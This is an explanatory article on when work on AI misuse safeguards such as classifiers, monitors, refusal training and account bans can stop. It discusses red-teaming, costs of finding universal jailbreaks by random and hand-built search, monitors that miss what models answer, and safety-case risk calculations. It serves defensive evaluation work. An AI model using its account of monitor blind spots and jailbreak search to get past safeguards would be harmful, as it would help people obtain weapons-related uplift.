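# Deciding When Work on an AI Safeguard Is Finished Enough to Stop

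## What does it mean for work on a safeguard to be finished?

An AI safeguard is a technical or procedural measure meant to keep a deployed AI system from giving harmful help. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use safeguards because a model that can explain a lab result to a patient may also be able to help someone prepare a biological weapon. No known safeguard stops every attempt to get harmful help, so a developer has to decide when a safeguard is good enough to rely on, and a research manager or funder has to decide when the people and money behind it would do more good elsewhere.

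Judging whether a safeguard was finished mattered less before 2025, because companies could say that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 essay from AI Lab Watch, a site that grades AI companies on safety, describes how this changed within about three months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all came to say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists build biological weapons, but that safeguards prevented it. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the harm an AI system makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Once a company concedes that the uplift may be real, its claim to be safe depends on its safeguards. AI Lab Watch thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their safeguards, though not a complete argument, and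 that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing.

### One request and the barriers in its way

Suppose someone who intends to build a weapon asks a chatbot for help with one of the steps. The first barrier may be an identity check, which ties an account to a real person or organisation. Anthropic uses such checks mostly to give people more access. The public gets Claude Fable 5.1, while vetted people and organisations can get the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. An identity check fails if the vetted person has bad intentions or if somebody else gets hold of the account.

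Next, the request goes to a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A larger classifier then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. Cybersecurity requests that the probe misses never reach the larger classifier. When the system blocks a request, most users instead get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

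Classifiers also make the opposite error of blocking harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

If a request gets past the classifier, the model itself may still decline it, because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests (refusal training). A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request Astra did not refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate (the share of harmful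 attempts that get through in a given test) was 8.5%. That rate describes one set of attacks against one layer. It also doesn't show whether the successes were isolated or came from a universal jailbreak, which would be far worse because it can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain.

An output classifier may still catch the answer on its way out. If it doesn't, the user gets the answer, and the only safeguard left is monitoring, in which the company looks through past activity for signs of misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that misuse spread over many requests can look harmless one request at a time, and that a company can act on the pattern if it can tie the requests to one account. It can then ban the account or treat it with more suspicion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, explains that Astra refuses a broader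 range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as high risk. Bans fail when the banned person comes back under another name. Stronger identity or payment checks make each new account harder to open, so monitoring depends partly on the sign-up barrier, even though that barrier looks the weakest.

Developers stack these layers and call the result defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that they do this because each technique has limitations. They hope one layer will catch what another misses, but a layer's overall catch rate can be a misleading measure of how much protection it adds. Suppose a model would answer 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a monitor catches 90% of the 1,000. If the monitor's misses are spread evenly, 10 harmful requests get past both. If it catches only half of the 100 that the model would answer, 50 get past both. The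 monitor can still catch 90% overall in that case, because it does better on requests the model would have refused anyway.

Real monitors seem closer to the second case. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven of them at a common threshold. Each caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. (The ratio in the invented example is 1.9.) In 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors, both missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. These monitors and models were openly available, so the size of the overlap inside a company's private system could be quite different. Even so, multiplying the layers' failure rates is not safe without evidence that the layers fail independently.

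### Four decisions under one word

When people say that work on a safeguard can stop, they may mean any of four decisions. A company can release a model it has been holding back. A test team can end a round of testing. A manager can move a safeguard from research to maintenance, where a few engineers keep it working and nobody tries to invent a better one. And a funder, or a company's research leadership, can stop funding a whole line of research.

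Companies often release a model well before research on its safeguards is done. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, an improved classifier reduced the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release while a new wave of testing was still under way.

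Deciding when to end a round of testing is a narrower, more statistical question. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, presents a tool that ends testing once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks of ability, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Safeguards are a harder case because stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare and a single one may be what the test is meant to find. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

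The four decisions can come at very different times, as a hypothetical project shows. A company builds a classifier to block dangerous biology requests, and a foundation pays a university group to study the technique behind it. In April the company releases its model with the classifier set so broadly that it blocks nine in ten biology questions, including harmless ones. Releasing the model is right because little harmful help can get out, and people with no interest in biology get a better model. All the other work should continue. The red team (people or programs used to look for failures before attackers do) has barely started on the narrower classifier that should replace the broad one. Researchers still have to reduce the over-refusal, and they need the university's technique to do it.

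By June the red team has spent 300 hours testing the narrower version. Eight per cent of its attempts get through, and that figure has hardly changed over the last 100 hours. This round of testing can end because it has clearly shown that the narrower version performs badly. But it would be a mistake to put that version into service, move the researchers to other projects, or cut the grant.

In November, after several retrainings, 1% of attempts get through and the classifier blocks 2% of harmless questions. The last two retrainings changed neither number, so most of the researchers leave, and two engineers stay on to rerun old attacks and fix any problems they find. This move to maintenance is sensible, but the company also has a stronger model nearly ready, and nobody has finished testing the classifier with it. The company would be wrong to release that model now or to call off its tests.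 The grant to the university group should also continue, because the group has a promising idea for protecting the new model.

By the following spring, the idea has failed. The group's best results only match what the company's engineers get by adding training data, so the foundation is right to end the grant. The same month, a new universal jailbreak starts circulating. The company has to move researchers back to the classifier, run new tests and hold back the stronger model.

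### Why defensive work has no natural end

Part of the trouble in that last spring is that attackers respond to safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* assumes that after release people will find new ways around the safeguards, and that more people will try. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks can't reproduce this. Adaptive testing, in which the tester knows the defence and adjusts to it, comes closer, but it still measures only what those testers could do that month.

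The models that safeguards cover also change. OpenAI has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, and Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because the model's abilities had grown. A model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it. AISI warned in 2024 that outside advances, such as new software for running models as agents, may bring out abilities that nobody saw at release.

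Safeguard failures are also hard to notice. Users tend to complain about faults in ordinary software, but someone who has talked a model into helping with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet. A log that shows no failures may mean that nothing got through, or that the monitor misses the same things the model does. People outside the developer know even less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and developers differ widely in how much they share.

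The requirements for a safeguard sometimes loosen over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak rates zero. A developer that never revisits its requirements will keep over-refusing requests and using staff time to guard some things that no longer need it.

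### The UK institute's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, comes closest to giving a general procedure for deciding whether safeguards suffice. It summarises a longer paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

First, the developer states the requirement, meaning what the safeguards must prevent, ideally along with the kinds of attacker it has in mind and the assumptions it makes. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use, which AISI sorts into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep dangerous people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Third, the developer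 gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, which can come from red teams, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to produce some of this evidence or check it, for instance through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report failures. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessment after release. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it.

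The stopping decision comes in step five and is mainly about release. It also affects testing, since a developer that finds its evidence sufficient does not need to gather more before launch. The steps include no rule for moving researchers off a safeguard or ending a grant.

They also leave the hardest part of the release decision to the developer. AISI shows how to turn a usage rule against malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" carry them out with the model. No safeguard meets that requirement if it is taken literally. Anthropic itself describes getting past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". So the developer has to add how often the safeguard may fail, against which users and after how much effort on their part, and the answer at step five depends almost entirely on what it adds.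 Two companies could follow all five steps honestly with the invented project's November classifier, which lets 1% of attempts through, and one could release while the other went back to work.

The requirement tends to come from the company's own documents. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores all twelve, notes that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold the companies accountable. A company therefore judges itself against a standard it wrote. AISI acknowledged the gap a few months after publishing the steps, when it asked which measurements of a safeguard should count and what thresholds on them would fit a given level of risk. It suggested, as one option among several, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that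 a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Four criteria can supply what step five lacks. Attacker effort is the time, money and skill needed to get past a safeguard, and a developer using this criterion stops when that is more than the attackers it worries about can manage. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the safeguards are in place. The developer compares it with a risk threshold, the level above which it says it will not deploy. Strength of evidence is how much confidence a result, such as a month of failed attacks, justifies. Return on further work is how much another month on this safeguard would achieve compared with a month spent on something else, and it matters most for deciding when to reassign a team or let a grant lapse.

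## How much must an attack cost before a safeguard is strong enough?

Under the criterion of attacker effort, a safeguard is strong enough when beating it takes more effort than the attackers of concern can or will spend. OpenAI applies a similar criterion to GPT-5.6, the model family it released in mid-2026. It accepts that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and tries to make them so hard to find that an attacker "would need to spend considerable time and effort".

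Setting a minimum attack cost lets a developer stop work without pretending its safeguard is unbreakable. But someone has to measure the cost of an attack and decide how much is enough, and researchers have made much more progress on the measurement.

### Safes, keys and software flaws

Safe makers and cryptographers have used the same criterion for decades. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they resist attack. To earn a TL-30 rating, a safe's door must resist a team with hand and power tools for 30 minutes, counting only the time when a tool is on the safe. A safe with this rating can still be opened, so its owner has to make sure that an alarm brings someone within half an hour.

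Designers of encryption can often calculate the cost of an attack instead of testing for it. If an attacker can only get in by guessing the key, each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used keys of 56 binary digits. That allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, too many for almost anyone to try at the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Computing had become far cheaper since 1977. Because prices can change this much, a cost threshold of this kind needs an expiry date, or at least someone to recheck the cost of an attack periodically.

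The cost of finding a software flaw is harder to estimate, because nobody can calculate how long the search will take. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed measuring a program's security by the market price of a new, working flaw in it. If a standing offer of $10,000 goes unclaimed, a flaw presumably costs more than that to find. Jailbreaks are similarly unpredictable to search for, so Schechter's measure probably suits them best. However, the fullest public attempt to price jailbreaks uses an estimate of the search cost rather than a market price.

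### FAR.AI's leaderboard

That attempt comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI was formerly xAI). They started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 by hand, for a total of 1,500 candidate attacks.

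The candidates had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are technical, and outside specialists reviewed them. The rest are less technical, but their harmful purpose is obvious. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72.

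Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they screened the candidates first. They tried each candidate on 8 requests from each domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's 8, they tried it on 24 new ones from that domain, and if it succeeded on half of those too, they tried it on all 72.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (6.3% of candidates) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%). Hand-built candidates worked far more often, with 385 successes on Grok (77%) and 231 on Gemini (46%). Neither search found any for Fable 5 or Sol, or for their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Since FAR.AI's headline costs come from the random search, an experienced attacker would probably pay much less.

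### From attempts to dollars

To put a price on this, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors get a longer test of their reliability, and the search ends with the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is then roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

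The longer test takes 103 attempts, enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of passing the worse one and a 20% chance of rejecting the better one. The first 8 attempts count towards the 103, so a candidate that survives the screen needs 95 more. If a share *s* of the candidates survives, the average candidate takes 8 + 95*s* attempts. The number of candidates the attacker tries depends on how common working ones are, and averages 50 if one in 50 works.

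The published estimate for Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain is $102. The paper doesn't give the inputs behind individual estimates, but we can work out the share of candidates that survive the screen from a second estimate, of $719, for an attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full 103 attempts. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time survives the screen in about 97% of cases, so skipping it changes little except the number of attempts. The screening attacker must therefore average about 103 × 102/719, or 14.6, attempts per candidate. Since every candidate gets 8 attempts and survivors get 95 more, about 7% of candidates survive, from (14.6 − 8)/95.

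The other inputs are assumptions. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents. FAR.AI's headline figures imply that it spent about $3,650 on the random search of Grok, which began with 40,000 attempts, so the real average was below about 9 cents. At 5 cents an attempt, a candidate costs 73 cents. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker tries an average of 50 to find one that works and spends $36.50.

The correction for near-duplicates raises this figure. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two candidates as the share of all their distinct building blocks that appear in both. For 20 equally good jailbreaks, the correction is 1 plus 19 times their average overlap. An average overlap of 9.5% makes the correction about 2.8, and multiplying $36.50 by 2.8 gives the published $102.

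This correction is the most debatable part of the formula. It assumes that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. But an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool would find a working candidate after about 50 tries, however similar the 20 were, so $36.50 is the better estimate for that attacker. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with different building blocks, who may not have the one idea that works.

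Timm and colleagues estimate these costs for finding one universal jailbreak, with the screen and the correction included:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
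| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), leads with different figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 as a whole and $24 for its cyber domain. These are averages, calculated by dividing FAR.AI's spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Every extra jailbreak lowers the average, even if it barely differs from the last one. This is why cyber can be Grok's cheapest domain by the average but, at $206, the most expensive of its four broken domains in the table. The overall figure is higher than the cyber one because an attack that works in several domains counts only once in the total. The technical results don't support the announcement's claim that $58 is enough for an attack that extracts harmful information in every domain. The $58 average counts any jailbreak that was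 universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

"Over $14,200" means that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that cell. With zero successes the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues used three instead, the largest expected number of successes compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none. The result is a statistical lower bound, so if a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind, finding it would probably cost at least that much.

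The bound may be looser than it looks. All twelve of these cells show the same $14,200, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt. The figure is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates, even though an attacker who skips the screen makes 103 attempts on a hopeless candidate and one who screens makes 8. If the bound assumes 103 attempts for everyone, as it seems to, the bound for a screening attacker would be nearer $1,100. Fable 5 and Sol would still come out well ahead of Grok and Gemini, but by much less than the hundredfold gap that FAR.AI advertises.

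Biology is the only domain where testing found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok 4.5, whose predecessor Grok 4.3 had ten there. But the automated scorer missed 20 of the 60 biology successes that human reviewers had confirmed. If it misses a third of successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, or the scorer would hardly have detected the ten for Grok 4.3. Still, it could have missed a strong biology jailbreak much more easily than a cyber one, since it missed only 11% of cyber successes.

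### Measuring in expert hours

AISI, the UK institute, measures how long an expert needs to break a safeguard, which is closer to the safe rating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Companies had made progress, but AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With them, it got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

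Unlike FAR.AI's fixed list, an expert can notice what nearly worked and try something else. But the result depends heavily on the expert. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) calls time "a pretty rough metric" and notes that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved. A safeguard that took the 2026 team seven hours to break could therefore be stronger than one that took the 2025 team seven hours. AISI estimates that a novice would take far longer than either team, but nobody has published how much longer.

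A single time for a whole model would also hide large differences between kinds of harm. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. He attributes the differences to the effort companies put into particular safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

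The figures from 2026 are harder to compare. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that no ordinary attacker would get. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, and AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. In mid-July, FAR.AI ran its candidates on GPT-5.6 Sol and found nothing. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI drew most of its attacks from public material and didn't adjust them to the model's responses, while AISI's experts could see which parts of the defence were stopping them.

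OpenAI's own search suggests a third price. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips to look for universal jailbreaks automatically, which would cost $700,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, against 83% with the blocking turned off. Further fixes reduced the 10% to zero. The $700,000 is the cost of the whole search, not of one jailbreak. The available estimates for breaking GPT-5.6 are therefore a few hours of work by experts with inside access, more than $14,200, and $700,000 for a search that didn't succeed.

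OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model, describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol but gives no estimate in hours or dollars, so the comparison is no easier. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks.

### What a price leaves out

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, which lowers the cost per attacker. If they spend $14,200 finding it and pass it to 99 other people, the cost falls to $142 each, and the other 99 need no skill. By contrast, a burglar who opens one safe in 30 minutes needs about as long for the next, and finding one DES key doesn't reveal another.

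Companies can limit this by fixing jailbreaks quickly. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their building blocks because they expected companies to have patched exact copies of well-known attacks. A jailbreak that costs $14,200 is worth much less to an attacker if it lasts a day than if it lasts six months. Neither FAR.AI's dollar figure nor AISI's hours account for that lifetime, although it matters for the same reason that an alarm matters to the owner of a safe. FAR.AI's formula also leaves out labour, building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts, all of which an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for.

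A price for universal jailbreaks also doesn't account for harmful help that a model gives without one. OpenAI worries less about isolated failures, because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns and finding a separate jailbreak for each would be very laborious. If each request gets through 90% of the time, the chance that 50 in a row get through is about 0.5%. In biology, OpenAI also expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting, so refusals and bans would accumulate.

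But some dangerous questions need only one answer. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a test after the model's limited release in which Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. The best models refuse more than 90%. A user could get any hazardous answers among the remaining third just by asking. When Timm and colleagues put their own 72 biology requests to Sol ten times each without a jailbreak, none got an answer that counted as harmful help. The two tests used different requests and scoring, which is probably enough to explain the gap, and a developer would want to know about both results.

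Automation can make attacks cheaper, much as faster computers made DES cheaper to break. FAR.AI's toolkit is already an example, since its random search needs no expertise once the program is written. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the target, because running them at scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can work particularly well on the most robust models. So the $14,200 bound for Fable 5 and Sol comes from attacks poorly suited to breaking them.

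Attackers can also choose their target. The main point of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. For an attacker who would be content with any of the four, a universal jailbreak in chemistry costs about $102, however well Anthropic and OpenAI defend their models. That cost would stay the same even if Anthropic spent a year raising the cost of jailbreaking its own model from $14,200 to $142,000.

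The extra work is worth more when the best-defended model is also the most capable. AISI argues that strong safeguards on leading systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common, which gives society time to prepare. The delay may be short. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a user close to nothing.

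No one has established how much an attack must cost before attackers give up. Timm and colleagues label anything below $500 weak, $500 to $5,000 moderate, and more than $5,000 strong, but they don't derive those bands from what attackers can afford. A cost of $5,000 might deter a lone amateur, but OpenAI's cyber threat model includes mid-tier nation states and organised criminals, who would not be deterred. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", for whom even $142,000 may be a small part of the budget.

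The estimates are also too sensitive to their assumptions for a $500 threshold to mean much. Across the five domains, Grok's median cost is $164 with the 8-attempt screen, $122 with a 3-attempt screen and $925 with none. An assumption about how the attacker works can therefore move Grok from weak to moderate without any change in its safeguards. The ranking of the models is more stable. In every variation Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and Fable 5 and Sol stayed at the top. The measure is therefore much more useful for comparing models than for deciding when work on a model's safeguards is finished.

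FAR.AI doesn't claim to know what dollar figure is enough. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard and describes as a floor, sets no dollar threshold. A model meets the Standard if no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably get harmful help in the five domains. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model can resist more expensive or less familiar attacks. Developers can pass by using defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed, so a developer that fails has left out protection it could have had. FAR.AI plans to raise the bar as attacks and defences improve.

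That is a fair reply to the objection, but it means the Standard can justify continuing work on a safeguard, not stopping it. After the July results, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had a clear reason to keep working. To decide whether to stop, Anthropic and OpenAI still needed an estimate of how many people would pay more than $14,200 for a jailbreak and how much harm they could do with it.

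## How is attacker cost turned into a limit on remaining risk?

To estimate harm from the effort an attack takes, a developer has to guess how many people would make that effort, how many of them would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, carry out the whole calculation for a hypothetical developer. Their paper fills in the step that AISI's general procedure leaves to the developer, and it measures effort in time instead of dollars.

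The developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more expected harm than some threshold T, which might be a number of deaths a year. Expected harm is the probability of harm times its size, so a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people counts as 50 deaths a year.

The argument covers only novices who have little or no relevant experience, have less than $30,000, and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts have to vouch that the assistant couldn't add much risk in any other way. That is a lot to ask, because Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about better-funded groups. A developer who shares that worry would need a second safety case, tested by a stronger red team. Even a novice could afford a jailbreak at FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200, so price alone wouldn't be much of a barrier. Clymer and colleagues have their developer buy jailbreaks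 on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

### What the red team measures

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone following this route to a weapon would need to ask. Red team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it tested.

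The red team should do better than real novices would, so that any error in the estimate is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. The developer hires people with a record of beating safeguards and pays them for each success. These red teamers own no shares in the company, because a shareholder gains from a release and so has a reason to fail. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires.

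Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Members of the main team keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned one of them, the developer adds that delay to their score.

The developer also has to allow for patching. It retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, and Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day. A novice with a new universal jailbreak might therefore get three useful answers before it stops working, while a red-teamer could get through the entire list in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, so that the curve accounts for how long a jailbreak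 lasts.

### From hours to expected harm

An "uplift model" converts the curve into a risk estimate. Its basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average chance of success covers all attackers, some of whom would spend three weeks on the project and others a year. It equals ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, then compares the difference, called the uplift, with T.

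The red team's work enters through *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker makes five useful requests a day, so that 100 requests to an unguarded model take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the chance of success that the unguarded model would have given in 20. Clymer and colleagues write this as

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

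where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number made per day and *E*(*r*) is the time spent on evasion. "Pre" and "post" refer to the model before and after the developer adds safeguards.

In this model, safeguards only delay attackers, and delay reduces risk only if it makes some of them give up or run out of time. For example, if all of 100 attackers would spend 20 days but only 20 of them would spend 80 days, safeguards that take 80 days to get past would stop 80 of the 100 attackers. The reduction in risk therefore depends on how patient attackers are, which the developer estimates by asking experts.

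When safeguards are very strong, the equation can give attackers a lower estimated chance of success than they would have had with no AI. This is because it is based on the assumption that attackers keep using the assistant however little it helps them. A sensible attacker would go back to textbooks and search engines, so it is safer to assume that people who give up on the assistant still have the no-AI chance of success.

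### Acting before the threshold is passed

Three policies connect the estimate to decisions. The developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above T. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including by searching the internet and black markets for jailbreaks that others have found. If estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

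Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they test whether it would be short enough by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass T, because attackers still need a long time to finish even with full access. A developer that reacts within a month would therefore be in time.

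This works only for slow attacks. If someone could cause large-scale harm within days of getting the jailbreak, a month would be far too long, and the paper leaves such threats as an open problem. The approach also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

A developer using this safety case could stop improving a safeguard while estimated risk stays below T. It would still need to keep testing the safeguard and retain the people who would have to repair it within a month, because the safety argument depends on this work.

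### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the calculation. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and each success would kill 1,000 people. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time without the AI and 1% of the time with an unguarded AI. The expected number of deaths a year is therefore 100 without the AI and 1,000 with it, so the uplift is 900.

Now add safeguards. A share *p* of the attackers persists and gets the full benefit of the AI, and the rest fall back to 0.1%. The uplift is

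100 × 1,000 × [1% × *p* + 0.1% × (1 − *p*)] − 100 = 900*p* deaths a year

If the share of attackers who persist, *p*, is 20%, the uplift is 180. If the limit on uplift, T, is 50, the developer needs *p* to be below about 5.6%. It therefore has to keep working until its safeguards defeat more than 94% of attackers, up from 80%.

The answer changes a great deal if one of the guesses is wrong by a factor of ten:

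| Guess | Uplift at *p* = 20% if the true value is ten times lower | Highest *p* that meets T | Uplift at *p* = 20% if the true value is ten times higher | Highest *p* that meets T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts a year | 18 | 56% | 1,800 | 0.56% |
| 1,000 deaths per success | 18 | 56% | 1,800 | 0.56% |
| 1% success with the AI | 0 | any | 1,980 | 0.51% |
| 0.1% success without the AI | 198 | 5.1% | 0 | any |

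The uplift is 18 deaths a year if *p* is actually 2%, and 900 if everyone persists. The highest acceptable *p* is 0.56% if T is 5, and 56% if T is 500.

Errors can also combine. If the true numbers of attempts and of deaths per success are both ten times higher than estimated, *p* has to be below 0.056%. If both are ten times lower, the uplift without safeguards is only 9 deaths a year, and the developer could have released the model without them.

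Red-teaming improves only one of these guesses, *p*. Another month of tests might narrow the estimate of *p* from between 3% and 8% to about 5%. That helps if the limit is known to be 5.6%, but it does little good if the limit could just as well be 0.56% or 56%. Past a certain point, a developer would learn more by paying for better estimates of how many people try to build such weapons and how they fail.

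Experiments could improve the estimates of the two success rates. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should have people attempt tasks with and without an AI model. They find that red-team reports rarely include the comparison without AI, and that uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have been too small or lacked proper controls. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. Detecting a rise in success from 0.1% to 1% with that probability would take roughly 1,750 people in each group, all working for weeks on a task too dangerous to let them finish. Researchers therefore have to use safer tasks with higher success rates and then show that success at these predicts success at the dangerous ones.

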